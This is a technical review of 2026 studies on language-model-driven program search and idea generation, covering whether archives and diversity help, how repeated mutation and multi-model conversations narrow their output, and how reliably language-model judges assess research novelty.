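*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) measured how much progress comes from simply trying again. The task was to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. In the full method, an agent had to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write the code, test it and explain any difference from the prediction. When progress stopped, a second agent suggested a new way of looking at the problem.

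Smith ran ten versions of the search, most of them with parts of the method removed, and planned ten runs of each. For comparison, he collected 202 independent attempts, in which an agent started afresh each time. He then calculated the score to expect from the best of 15 such attempts, the same number as in one run of the search. These are the main results on the small benchmark used during the search:

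| Search | Average best score after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.794 |
| No scientific method, detailed feedback | 0.846 |
| 15 independent attempts | 0.846 |
| Minimal prompt with the last attempt | 0.890 |

Seven of the ten versions failed to beat independent attempts with the simpler of two prompts. The full method did worse than independent attempts while using about seven times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). A score that rises during a run is therefore poor evidence that the agent is learning, because the best score from independent attempts also rises as their number grows.

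The version with the minimal prompt (the problem, the testing interface, a baseline program and the last attempt) did beat the independent attempts. But Smith collected no independent attempts with that prompt, so the gain could come from the shorter instructions rather than from building on earlier work.

The lead also disappeared on a larger benchmark that the agents had not trained on. The best program from the full method scored 0.877, compared with 0.876 for the best independent attempt and 0.874 for the best program from the minimal prompt. Some searches had overfitted the small benchmark. In one run, the score on the larger benchmark rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 while the score on the small one kept rising. A search with an exact scorer can go wrong too if the scorer measures only a small part of what people want.

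Smith concludes that such agents mostly sample and recombine what they learned in training. This fits his results, but he used one model, GLM-4.7, on one problem that researchers have studied for decades. His experiments also tested the steps of the scientific method, and none of the ten versions isolated the effect of an archive.

Smith separately ran ShinkaEvolve and two other systems with archives, and their programs scored between about 0.85 and 0.86 on the larger benchmark. A modified version of one of these systems produced the highest score in the study, 0.882, but two repeats scored only 0.805 and 0.702, so a single high score is weak evidence of how well a system performs.

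### Feedback from earlier attempts

Smith also varied the feedback, showing agents either detailed results for each test case or only a total score. Without the scientific method, agents averaged 0.846 with detailed results and 0.811 with only the total. With the full method, detailed results did worse, averaging 0.794 compared with 0.832. Differences this small are uncertain with about ten runs each, but they suggest that more feedback doesn't always help an agent that already has a long prompt to read.

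The clearest case of an archive helping comes from Suwandi, Yin and Murphy (2026), in *Kernel Autoresearch for Open-Ended Model Discovery*. A kernel is a function that tells a statistical model how strongly its predictions at two points should be related. Agents wrote kernels as programs, and the system scored each kernel by how well it predicted unseen values. The archive kept the best kernel of each kind and supplied examples for later attempts.

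This system detects copies without a language-model judge. It computes each kernel's values on a fixed set of points and compares the results, so renaming a variable doesn't affect the comparison. A near copy receives a lower score but can still enter the archive, and the penalty is smaller if the kernel predicts well.

Over 12 searches of each type, the version with the archive had an average prediction error of 0.571, compared with 0.617 for independent proposals. It won 11 of the 12 paired comparisons. Both versions used the same models and number of iterations, so extra attempts don't explain the difference.

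Diversity may not explain the gain either. Suwandi and colleagues point out that the independent version lost the feedback from earlier iterations, the novelty check and the stored candidates all at once. It also kept only the best candidate from its last round, whereas the archive version could choose its final kernel from everything it had stored, so some of the gain may come from having more candidates to choose from at the end.

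A third version kept the archive but only let agents combine existing kernels. Its average error was 0.618, almost the same as for independent proposals, so the archive helped little when agents couldn't write new building blocks to add to it.

### Diversity by itself

Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, came closer to isolating the effect of diversity. They built 12 simple search programs by combining four ways of prompting the model with three ways of choosing parents. They then added filters to these programs, including a similarity test and judge modelled on ShinkaEvolve's, keeping the token budget fixed.

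Each number in the table is the average of the best scores from the 12 programs. Higher is better, including for the negative scores. The thresholds are 0.95 and 0.8, and the lower one sends more candidates to the judge:

| Task | No filter | Similarity, 0.95 | With judge, 0.95 | Similarity, 0.8 | With judge, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a job before a deadline | −91.94 | −95.79 | −95.93 | −91.68 | −94.82 |
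| Moving data between clouds | 0.0098 | 0.0097 | 0.0098 | 0.0097 | 0.0098 |
| Shortest tour of 100 cities | −1719 | −1777 | −1744 | −1775 | −1735 |
| Packing 26 circles | 2.44 | 2.19 | 2.33 | 2.34 | 2.26 |
| Writing a prompt for maths problems | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Adding the judge never raised the average above that of the search without a filter. On the tour of cities, the judge recovered some of what the similarity test had lost, presumably because it readmitted small improvements that looked like copies, such as a tour with two cities swapped.

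The circle-packing result and ShinkaEvolve's ablation seem to conflict because the two experiments measure resource use differently. ShinkaEvolve's budget is the number of programs tested, so a copy rejected before testing uses none of it. Sakarvadia and colleagues count tokens, including those spent on programs that the filter later excludes. A filter can therefore look useful when testing takes a lot of resources, but wasteful when most of the resources go to writing the programs.

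The filters also changed diversity less than one might expect. Diversity, measured as 1 minus the average similarity between programs, rose across all the filters from 0.02 to 0.06 on job scheduling, but only from 0.095 to 0.100 on the tour of cities, and it fell slightly on prompt writing. So the experiment is stronger evidence against these filters than against diversity in general.

Three established systems, ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and optimize_anything, averaged 0.259 for diversity on the tour of cities, far above the simple programs, but their tours were longer on average. They did slightly better than the simple programs on job scheduling and circle packing and worse on the other three tasks. With only three systems, the averages are very uncertain.

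In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect across 15 language models from around the time of GPT-4o. Each model searched for solutions to eight tasks, with two runs per task and 30 generations of ten candidates in each run. The researchers measured a candidate's novelty by its distance from the nearest earlier candidate.

A model's average novelty didn't predict its final score. The best predictor was how often the model improved on its best candidate so far, which explained about twice as much of the variation in final scores as its ability to solve the task without a search. Successful models made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region. Novelty made an improvement more likely only when the candidates in a generation were already fairly close together.

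The researchers then replaced some candidates with ones from a model worse at refining solutions. On a 60-city tour problem and a bin-packing task, results worsened steadily as that model's share grew. This suggests that refinement matters, although swapping models can change other things too.

However, the design made any benefit from stepping stones hard to detect. Parents always came from the top 20% of stored candidates, with better ones more likely to be picked. An odd candidate with a low score almost never became a parent, so the study measured the value of novelty in a search that rarely builds on low-scoring novel candidates.

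### Archives against refining the best

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with greedy search. A harness is the code around the model that chooses parents, builds prompts and stores results. The paper's baseline, sequential best-of-N, prompts a model for N rewrites of the best program so far, scores them and repeats with the new best. With N = 16, for example, 100 rounds produce 1,600 programs.

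They then added the parts of OpenEvolve step by step. OpenEvolve is an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system. It uses an archive, a MAP-Elites grid and several "islands", populations that evolve separately and sometimes exchange programs. In total, the researchers tested 30 designs with four models on three mathematical problems, for 12 model-problem pairs. Within each pair, every design generated the same number of programs.

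Luck matters a great deal in such searches, so they ran the baseline 30 or 100 times per pair and each alternative five times. They compared the best of the alternative's five runs with the best of five baseline runs drawn at random. Repeating the draw many times gave the probability that a design would beat the baseline on at least seven of the 12 pairs:

- **Choosing parents from several top programs:** none of the larger archives gave a significant gain on any pair.
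- **Choosing a random earlier program 20% of the time:** this design beat the baseline on most pairs in 91.4% of the draws, the best result of all.
- **The complete OpenEvolve design:** it did so in only 3.3% of the draws, the worst result.

Of these designs, the one with random parents comes closest to testing whether stepping stones help, because it sometimes builds on a weak program. Its p-value was 0.023 before correction for the number of designs tested and 0.678 after. With five runs per design, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

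The archive of top programs is a weaker test of diversity, since the runners-up may be near copies of the winner. OpenEvolve's poor result may not be due to diversity, because its design also makes fewer rewrites per round over more rounds and adds other programs to the prompt. Any of these changes could have hurt its performance.

Gupta and colleagues also found that early scores predict final ones. Halfway through, the rank correlation between a run's current and final scores was above 0.70 for 11 of the 12 pairs. They used this to stop weak runs early. One scheme started 12 runs with different designs and cut them to five, then two, then one at successive quarters of a full run. The total cost equalled five complete runs:

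12 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 5

The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five baseline runs. If runs that started slowly often finished with the best scores, stopping them early should have lowered the average. But this evidence is about whole runs, and a run that leads at every checkpoint may still contain weak programs that later prove useful.

### Which tasks rewarded exploration

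Most of that 1.4-point gain came from the Heilbronn triangle problem, where the aim is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The smallest model's score on it rose from 24.5% to 35.1%, which accounts for more than 60% of the total gain over all 12 model-problem pairs. Two other models gained nearly 4 points each, while the fourth lost almost 4. On the other two problems, circle packing and one about a mathematical inequality, no score changed by more than a point.

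Choosing parents at random also had mixed results. It gave nominally significant gains to two models on the Heilbronn triangle problem and to one on circle packing, but lowered scores for other combinations of model and problem. Whether exploration helps seems to depend on the model as well as the problem.

Starting with a broad search helped more consistently. Sakarvadia and colleagues spent part of the budget on independent rewrites of the starting program, then refined up to 15 of the best. They removed only near-identical copies, those with a similarity above 0.98. On all five tasks, combining the two stages did better than spending the whole budget on either independent attempts or step-by-step refinement. Giving the best early program to ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and optimize_anything raised their final scores by 2–21%.

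Requiring more variety among the starting programs made the results worse, because weaker programs then replaced some of the stronger ones. The broad start therefore helped mainly by finding a strong program to refine. It explores, but it selects programs for their early quality, which is almost the opposite of keeping a poor program for its long-term promise.

Tanveer (2026), in *LEVI*, makes the opposite choice and keeps weak starting programs if they are distinct. The system prompts a model for a series of solutions, each meant to differ from the last, and uses them to set up a quality-diversity archive. Tanveer removed parts of this design on two tasks, with the same small model and three runs of each version:

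| Version | Transaction Scheduling | Spot Scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Full archive and varied start | 68.3 | 50.2 |
| Simpler measures of variety | 68.0 | 45.2 |
| No varied start | 62.8 | 42.3 |

Keeping different approaches in an archive can help only if more than one of them is worth pursuing. In Transaction Scheduling, the task of ordering database operations to minimize conflicts, one family of programs dominated, and richer measures of variety made almost no difference. In Spot Scheduling, a program decides when to use cheap computers that may be withdrawn at any moment. Several families of programs were competitive there, and the richer measures added 5 points.

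The varied start helped on both tasks, but the reason is less clear. On Spot Scheduling, the full system came close to its peak after about 50 of 750 tests, which left little time for weak programs to produce strong descendants. The varied start may instead have helped by finding a good program early, as in the initialization study. Starting with the same programs but discarding the weak ones would distinguish between these explanations.

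A third task, assigning parts of a large language model to processors, needed a larger change in approach. LEVI sends about 10% of its requests to a stronger model, which receives good programs from different families and must propose one from a new family. With the same spending, LEVI reached 63.9 with these requests and stalled at 57.2 with the small model alone. The stronger model found families that the small one never reached, so at least part of the gain may come from its greater ability. On Transaction Scheduling, the small model alone scored slightly higher, 67.4 against 64.7, so the requests for new approaches were an unnecessary expense.

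## Repeated mutation without selection: how output narrows

In the program searches above, scores determined which programs became parents. When such a search fills up with similar programs, the cause could be the scoring or the model that writes the programs. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed the scoring to isolate the model's effect. They prompted a language model to change a small program, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every change that gave a valid program.

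The programs steer an agent around a grid. Their language has only three commands for controlling the order of events, three logical operators, four sensor tests (such as whether there is a wall), three directions and four actions. At each step, the model received the current program, the rules of the language and an instruction such as "Generate a modified version of the program." It didn't receive the earlier programs in the chain.

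Gurkan and colleagues ran 150 chains, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs. Most of the work used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model. For comparison, they ran another 150 chains with a classical method that needs no language model and replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated part.

### Programs and their skeletons

The researchers counted new programs in two ways. One count treated any difference in the code as a new program. The other reduced each program to a skeleton, which keeps the overall structure but replaces the details with general labels. Their example is a program that runs two commands in turn. In plain English, the program and its skeleton are:

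| | Program | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|
| First command | If there is a wall ahead, turn left; otherwise go forward | If (sensor test) (direction), (action); otherwise (action) |
| Second command | While there is not a resource ahead, turn right | While (logical operator) (sensor test) (direction), (action) |

Changing the left turn to a right turn gives a new program with the same skeleton, but adding a second "if" command changes the skeleton too.

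The classical chains visited an average of about 270 different programs and 143 skeletons. Of the language-model chains, 71% visited fewer than 100 programs and 87% visited fewer than 20 skeletons. In each chain with fewer than 20 skeletons, over 93% of the 300 mutations produced a skeleton that the chain had already visited. Most chains made nearly all their discoveries in the first 50 to 100 steps.

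After that, many chains kept returning to earlier programs. In one, the model spent most of the 300 steps alternating between two programs. Loops of two steps were common, and the average loop length ranged from 3.4 to 5.6 steps, depending on the instruction. For skeletons, the most common loop was a single step, in which the model changed a detail and left the structure unchanged.

### Prompts and models

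The instruction made a large difference. Gurkan and colleagues ran four of the wordings 30 times each from the same starting program. These are the average counts after 300 steps, with the classical method's average over all three starting programs for comparison:

| What the instruction asked for | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
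| Minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| A slightly restructured program | 44 | 16 |
| A small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |
| Classical method, no instruction | about 270 | about 143 |

The researchers describe the effect of wording as hard to predict. For example, five instructions asking for slight, small or minor changes each led to only 4 programs from the smallest starting program, while "minor but meaningful" led to 41. But their full results show a clearer pattern. Four of the 50 instructions asked for something creative or exploratory, and all four led to more than 20 skeletons from every starting program. The only other instruction to do so asked for "structural changes".

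Some of the narrowing therefore comes from the model following its instructions, at least 19 of which asked for small changes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the neutral request for "a modified version" led to only 9 to 17 skeletons. Small changes could also have added up to large ones over 300 steps if the model hadn't kept returning to the same programs.

The amount of narrowing also depended on the model. In a test of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with the same skeleton. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced as many as 225 skeletons, well above the classical average. Reasoning also increased variety in the Gemini model. Gurkan and colleagues suggest that the convergence is intrinsic to mutation by language models, but the GPT-5 Mini result is hard to reconcile with that as a general rule.

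These comparisons used one chain for each combination of model and instruction, and a single chain can be misleading. In the test of 50 wordings, the exploratory instruction produced 86 skeletons from the medium-sized program, far below the average of 140 it produced in the 30 repeats from the same program.

The experiment also left out most of what a real search does. It had no selection, so nothing rewarded the model for leaving a familiar structure. The researchers leave open whether selection would make a search more or less likely to get stuck in this way. They also note that results might differ with richer programming languages, which are much more common in training data.

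### How an archive grows without widening

Narrow output can be hard to notice in an archive, because the number of entries keeps rising. With the largest starting program, the request for a small mutation led to 224 different programs but only 3 skeletons. Suppose a search stored the programs from that chain, or from the exploratory chain with the same starting program:

| Instruction | Entries if the filter rejects exact copies | Entries if the filter rejects repeated skeletons |
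|---|---|---|
| A small mutation | 224 | 3 |
| Exploratory modifications | 278 | 168 |

The two archives are nearly the same size by the measure in the first column, but one has 56 times the range of the other by the measure in the second. Every parent or example the search draws from the narrower archive will have one of three structures, however many entries that archive holds.

An archive like this can grow for a long time. The skeleton above has slots for two sensor tests, two directions and three actions. Its logical operator has to be NOT, because the other two operators take two conditions each. So 4² × 3² × 4³ = 9,216 programs share this skeleton.

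A similarity threshold of the kind used in program search would catch many single substitutions. But two programs with the same structure might both pass if they differ in every detail, because their text can look quite different.

Counting skeletons is also an incomplete measure, because what the program does usually matters more. Replacing a left turn with a right turn keeps the skeleton but can send the agent somewhere else. One of the starting programs contains the command `IF(IS_WALL(RIGHT), MOVE_FORWARD, MOVE_FORWARD)`, which has a different skeleton from a plain `MOVE_FORWARD` but does the same thing, since it moves the agent forward whether or not there is a wall.

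Gurkan and colleagues never ran the programs, so some of the classical method's 143 skeletons may be redundant in this way. They also cite *Digital Red Queen* (2026), in which competing programs converged in behaviour but not in code. Textual, structural and behavioural variety can each change without the others.

### Conversations between models

The model in a mutation chain can't tell that it is repeating itself, because it receives only the current program. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied models whose prompts did include their history, in the form of recent messages and a selection of older ones. Three copies of a model talked to each other for up to 1,000 rounds without a topic or task. The main experiment used five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with three runs of each.

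Kong and colleagues use "semantic collapse" for conversations whose vocabulary keeps growing while their range of meaning stays small or shrinks. They divided each conversation into blocks of ten rounds and turned each block into an embedding. Their main measures were:

- **Within-run diversity:** 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁), the distance between the embedding of block t and that of the first block.
- **Cross-run diversity:** the average distance between separate runs at the same point in the conversation.
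- **Vendi score:** roughly, the share of passages that are effectively different in meaning. For ten passages, it is 0.1 if they all have the same embedding and 1 if they are all unrelated.

In the second half of the conversations, the average distance from the opening was only 0.192. The Vendi score fell from 0.716 in the first third to 0.696 in the last. The decline was larger in a separate analysis based on word counts, where the effective number of topics per block fell from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100.

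When a conversation's distance from its opening levels off, that is weak evidence of narrowing, because the conversation could keep changing subject while staying equally far from where it began. The distance levels off in human discussions too. In a sample of Reddit threads, the average distance from the first comment was already 0.69 at the second comment and was 0.75 at the ninety-second.

The difference in breadth between people and models is more informative. Kong and colleagues took six questions from Reddit, had models discuss them, and compared equal amounts of text. The average Vendi score was 0.562 for people and 0.249 for models. The Reddit threads had more participants, but adjusting for this only reduced the gap from 0.313 to 0.225. "Collapse" is a slightly misleading name, since the models' scores fell by just 0.015 during these discussions and the conversations were narrow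 almost from the start.

Vocabulary was a poor guide to how output narrowed. After 500 rounds of the main experiment, the models had used an average of 3,572 different words, compared with the 3,382 expected from drawing words at random with the same frequencies. Almost any long text keeps adding new words, so an archive that measures novelty by wording will keep registering novelty.

### Thirteen attempted remedies

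Kong and colleagues tried 13 ways to make the conversations more varied, usually over 200 rounds. None reliably produced broader conversations that still made sense. They changed the prompts and personas, allowed longer messages, removed the long-term memory or diversified what it retrieved, mixed different models, varied the number of participants and injected random disturbances. One prompt told the models to treat their memories as a blacklist and choose a new direction each time. They also tried models with fewer safety restrictions and reduced one model's tendency to agree with others.

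Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0 to 2 increased the vocabulary of Phi-4, a Microsoft model, about 36-fold, but within-run diversity fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Much of the text had become gibberish, and different stretches of gibberish have nearly the same embedding.

The other failure came from reinforcement learning. The researchers rewarded a small model, Qwen-7B, for moving away in meaning from recent messages, from the opening and from the other speakers. This gave the only statistically significant rise in cross-run diversity, but the runs differed because each had degenerated into repeating its own nonsense. Within runs, the model made one early jump and then changed little. Diversity rose by 0.40 when measured from the first ten rounds, but by only 0.09, which wasn't significant, when measured from the next ten.

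The experiments could have missed modest benefits because they used three runs per condition and a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Some prompts did increase variety for individual models. A single model continuing from its own output also levelled off, so the participants' influence on each other isn't the only cause.

The conversations also took in less information from outside the model than most of the searches in earlier sections. OMNI-EPIC, for example, receives results from a physics simulator, and AutoDiscovery receives them from a dataset. The findings apply most directly to systems such as QDAIF, where models write the texts, supply the examples for later texts and rate the results.

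### TerraLingua's judge of novelty

A language-model judge can be told to ignore wording, and *TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, tests one such judge on a large body of text. Its simulation starts with 20 language-model agents on a grid, where they have to find food. They can reproduce, and each lives for at most 100 steps. They can also leave written notes, called artifacts, for others to read, copy and revise. A run lasts up to 3,000 steps.

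The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares each new artifact with all those from earlier steps and rates its novelty from 0 to 5. An artifact gets 0 if it fits an existing theme, purpose or template, even if the wording is new. It gets 3 if its purpose is distinct but predictable, and 5 if its direction has no meaningful overlap with anything earlier. The final score is the average of five ratings. Since the ratings don't affect the simulation, the agents can't learn to exploit the judge.

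Most artifacts scored 0. In the standard version of the simulation, only 0.4% scored above 3. The published examples suggest that high scores quickly become harder to get. A note at step 0 that read "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5, and an offer of cooperation one step later scored 1. High scores still appeared later, including 4.2 for a dying agent's farewell at step 208 and 4 for "I will not be forgotten" at step 369. But these examples come from different runs, and the paper reports the overall distribution of scores, not how they changed over time.

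The conditions are hard to compare because their populations lasted for different lengths of time. When food was abundant, 1.06% of artifacts scored above 4.2, five times the share in the standard version, but populations lasted 419 steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the standard version. If the most novel artifacts tend to come early, when there are few others to compare them with, a shorter run will have a higher share of them even if it is no more inventive.

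A useful artifact can also get a low score. In one run, agents repeatedly extended a survival guide with information from other notes. A revision that keeps the same purpose should score close to 0 under the judge's rules, even if it is much more useful than the original.

To measure this kind of progress, the researchers had another model trace which artifacts built on which. The longest line of descent averaged 175 steps in the standard version and 51 when agents couldn't read artifacts. A judge this strict may be useful for measuring novelty, but it would discard many of the improvements that later work depends on if it were used to filter an archive. The paper gives no figures for how well the judge's scores agree with people's.

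### Telling saturation from a lull

An archive is saturated when the search has stopped finding new kinds of entries and more of the same effort won't help. A temporary lull looks the same until it ends. Some of the mutation chains stayed in one small region for dozens of steps, then jumped to a different one and got stuck again. Anyone who stopped one of these chains during its first lull would have missed the jump.

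Counting the new skeletons in each batch of candidates helps show when a search stops finding new structures. Suppose three successive batches of 100 add 80, 75 and 78 programs to an archive, but only 12, 2 and 0 new skeletons. The archive keeps growing steadily after new skeletons have stopped appearing. The total of 14 skeletons wouldn't show this, because it doesn't include when each one appeared. Batches should also be longer than the search's usual lulls, or a batch with few new skeletons will be weak evidence that they have run out.

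Where candidates can be run, behaviour is a better test of whether they differ than structure is. For the grid programs, a researcher could run each new program on the same set of grids and record the agent's moves. Two programs that always make the same moves would count as one, even if their code differed. Suwandi and colleagues take this approach when they compare kernels by their values, as does *Enhanced POET* when it ranks agents.

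A baseline without a language model helps show whether the model or the search space is limiting the search. If random mutation from the same starting point keeps finding new behaviours after the model has stopped doing so, the model is the bottleneck. If both have stopped, the space may be nearly exhausted. Random mutation produces a lot of junk, so the comparison should count only candidates that meet a minimum standard. Stories and hypotheses have no obvious random mutation, but human writing on the same subject can serve as the baseline, as in the Reddit comparison.

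If the model is the bottleneck, changing the prompt or the model may restart the search. Gurkan and colleagues recommend running mutation chains without selection beforehand to find prompts that keep exploring. When a language-model judge does the counting, its scores also need checking. A researcher could mix a few human-written entries of a clearly new kind in with the candidates. If the judge scored those 0 too, a long run of zeros would be better evidence of a faulty judge than of a stalled search.

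## Novelty judges under test: the same ideas, different verdicts

Many systems that generate research ideas use language models to judge novelty, both to filter ideas and to report how novel the results are. To check such a judge, researchers need ideas whose novelty people have already assessed. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) took such ideas from peer reviews and used them to test six language models, changing one feature of the set-up at a time.

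### Labels from peer reviews

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews. Sternlicht and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to find passages in the 2026 reviews that affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A human annotator checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model on 47. The researchers then kept only the clearest cases:

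- **Novel:** most reviewers praised the paper's originality and none disputed it. The conference accepted the paper, and its average rating was in the top tenth for its research area.
- **Less novel:** most reviewers disputed the paper's originality and none praised it. The conference rejected the paper, and its rating was in the bottom tenth.

This left 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones. Each idea was the paper's abstract without the experimental results. The two groups differ in overall quality as well as novelty, so a judge could classify many ideas correctly just by recognizing good research.

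A second set kept the 154 novel ideas but paired them with ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model received only the name of a research area and an instruction to generate a novel idea, with no access to the literature. Nobody reviewed these ideas. The researchers assumed that each was less novel than any of the 154 human ones, which is why they call the labels weak.

To check this assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas came from a model. The strongest pairwise judge had disagreed with the label or failed to choose in 25 of them. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 and considered none of the generated ideas novel. This is good support for the labels because the check focused on the pairs most likely to be mislabelled. But it relies on one person, who may have recognized the style of generated text.

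### How the judges scored

The researchers used two formats. In pointwise judging, the model decides whether a single idea is novel enough for a leading conference. In pairwise judging, it picks the more novel of two ideas from the same research area. By default, they called the model three times for each single idea and six times for each pair, three with the ideas in each order, then took the majority verdict and counted an even split as a tie.

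For pairs, the table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, with ties counted as wrong. For single ideas, it gives macro-F1, the average of one score for "novel" and one for "not novel". Each score reaches 100 only if the judge applies that label to every idea it fits and to no others.

| Judge | Pairs, both human | Pairs, one generated | Single ideas, all human | Single ideas, half generated |
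|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0 | 39.6 | 60.7 | 69.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2 | 63.0 | 70.7 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.5 | 86.4 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 63.0 | 75.2 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.8 | 76.0 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.1 | 77.9 | 66.6 | 70.5 |

On the human pairs, five of the six judges scored within five points of each other. On the pairs with a generated idea, the same five ranged from 63.0% to 86.4%. A judge's score on human papers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will assess generated ideas, which is its intended task. Sonnet, the sixth judge, scored 39.6% on the pairs with a generated idea, below the 50% expected from a coin toss, because it tied on 35.1% of them. It chose the wrong idea on only about a quarter.

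### A sentence about reviewers

The largest swing came from two short prompts. One tells the judge that reviewers for a top AI conference found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asks which one they found novel. The other leaves out the reviewers and simply asks which idea is novel. These are the percentages correct on the pairs with a generated idea:

| Judge | Prompt mentions reviewers | Prompt doesn't mention them |
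|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.2 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.2 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.8 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

For GPT-5.4, the difference is 52.6 points. On the same pairs, the two prompts produced different verdicts 55.8% of the time. This result doesn't depend on the weak labels, because if a judge picks a different idea under each prompt, at least one verdict is wrong, whichever idea is more novel.

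The prompt that mentions reviewers improved every judge's score on pairs where one idea was generated, but it may have made the task easier in an unintended way. On the human pairs, it changed no judge's score by more than 1.3 points from the standard prompt when ties count as half right. Mentioning a conference may have led the judges to look for the idea that resembled a real conference paper. The effect remained when Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas in a shared format to remove differences of style, but a shared format doesn't hide differences in content, such as how specific a proposal is.

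Other changes helped some judges and hurt others. The standard prompt defines novelty and warns against crediting haphazard combinations of familiar methods. Removing the warnings from the prompt for single ideas raised GPT-5.4's score on the human ideas by 10.0 points and GPT-5.2's by 7.1, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 6.7 and GPT-5.1's by 6.0. Removing the definition as well left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 more than 5 points below their original scores, while Sonnet 4.5 gained 10.3 points. A prompt that works well with one judge may therefore need testing again with another.

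All six judges are older than the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may be steadier, but these results give no clear reason to expect it, since GPT-5.4, the newest GPT model of the six, had the largest swing.

The choice of prompt can also change which system wins a comparison. In another test, the judges compared ideas from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on questions whose right answers nobody knew. With Sonnet as the judge, Opus won 38.3% of the pairs under the standard prompt and 66.9% under the one that mentions reviewers.

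### Search, reasoning and repeated calls

Sternlicht and colleagues tried to improve the judges' verdicts by supplying five abstracts of relevant earlier papers for each idea, all published well before the conference deadline. This raised Opus 4.5's score by about 16 points on the pairs with a generated idea, but most changes were much smaller and some were negative.

They examined ten cases in which adding the abstracts changed GPT-5.4's verdict from correct to wrong. In one, reviewers had praised a new combination of two mathematical tools. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 classed both tools as familiar but rated the combination original. When given papers on each tool, it rated the idea unoriginal because it directly combined existing parts.

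The judge made the opposite mistake with a generated idea for a system that would link tastes and smells to images, language and sound. It first rejected the idea as a broad mixture of known components. After receiving five papers, none of which covered the whole idea, it called the idea novel. The prompt defined novelty in relation to the papers supplied, which probably encouraged the judge to rely on them too heavily.

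More searching didn't solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited web searches, scored 78 on single ideas, 11 points below Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. The two setups differ in model as well as search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching.

Reasoning effort also had little effect. Switching from high to low reduced scores by at most 7 points, and raised GPT-5.4's score on single ideas by about 6.

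Calling the judge six times per pair instead of twice, once in each order, reduced ties but raised accuracy by no more than 3.6 points for any judge, counting ties as half right. With two calls, a tie means that the judge chose different ideas in the two orders. This happened on 1.3% of the human pairs for Opus 4.6 and 27.3% for Sonnet 4.5. When a pair included a generated idea, the rates rose to 6.5% and 53.9%. Some of these reversals are probably random variation rather than an effect of the order.

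Finally, the researchers tested two evaluators that other teams had built specifically for novelty. The Idea Novelty Checker retrieves and ranks earlier papers before giving a verdict. The other evaluator comes from AI Scientist, a system that automates research, and searches the literature for up to ten rounds. The table compares them with the cheapest ordinary prompt, all using Opus 4.6 on single ideas:

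| Evaluator | Score, all human | Cost | Score, half generated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, low reasoning effort | 73.9 | $2.43 | 85.4 | $2.59 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | 56.0 | $30.11 | 64.2 | $30.66 |
| AI Scientist's evaluator | 65.2 | $77.91 | 77.2 | $82.05 |

The specialised evaluators may do poorly partly because of the threshold they set for novelty. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, AI Scientist's evaluator labelled too few of the human ideas novel, and the Idea Novelty Checker labelled too many. Either might do better with a different threshold, but a user who ran them as supplied would have paid more and got worse verdicts.

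### Reluctance to call an idea old

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) found that judges erred in one direction. Its benchmark, RINoBench, contains 1,381 research ideas from papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave numerical scores for novelty. The researchers combined these scores into a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative) and left out papers on which the reviewers disagreed by more than a point. Each judge received an idea and the abstracts of related papers, about 25 on average, and had to score the idea's novelty and give reasons.

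None of the seven models correctly identified any of the 15 test ideas in the lowest category. They mostly answered 3 or 4. The best model, GPT-5, had a macro-F1 of only 17.2 out of 100. The models' average errors ranged from 0.93 to 1.04 points, which is worse than the 0.86 they would have gotten by always answering 3.

The models' reasons were much more convincing than their scores. GPT-5's explanations covered most of the points that reviewers had made about what was old and what was new in an idea. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right. (Language models also prepared the summaries of the reviewers' reasons and compared them with the judges' explanations, so this match is less certain than the scores.)

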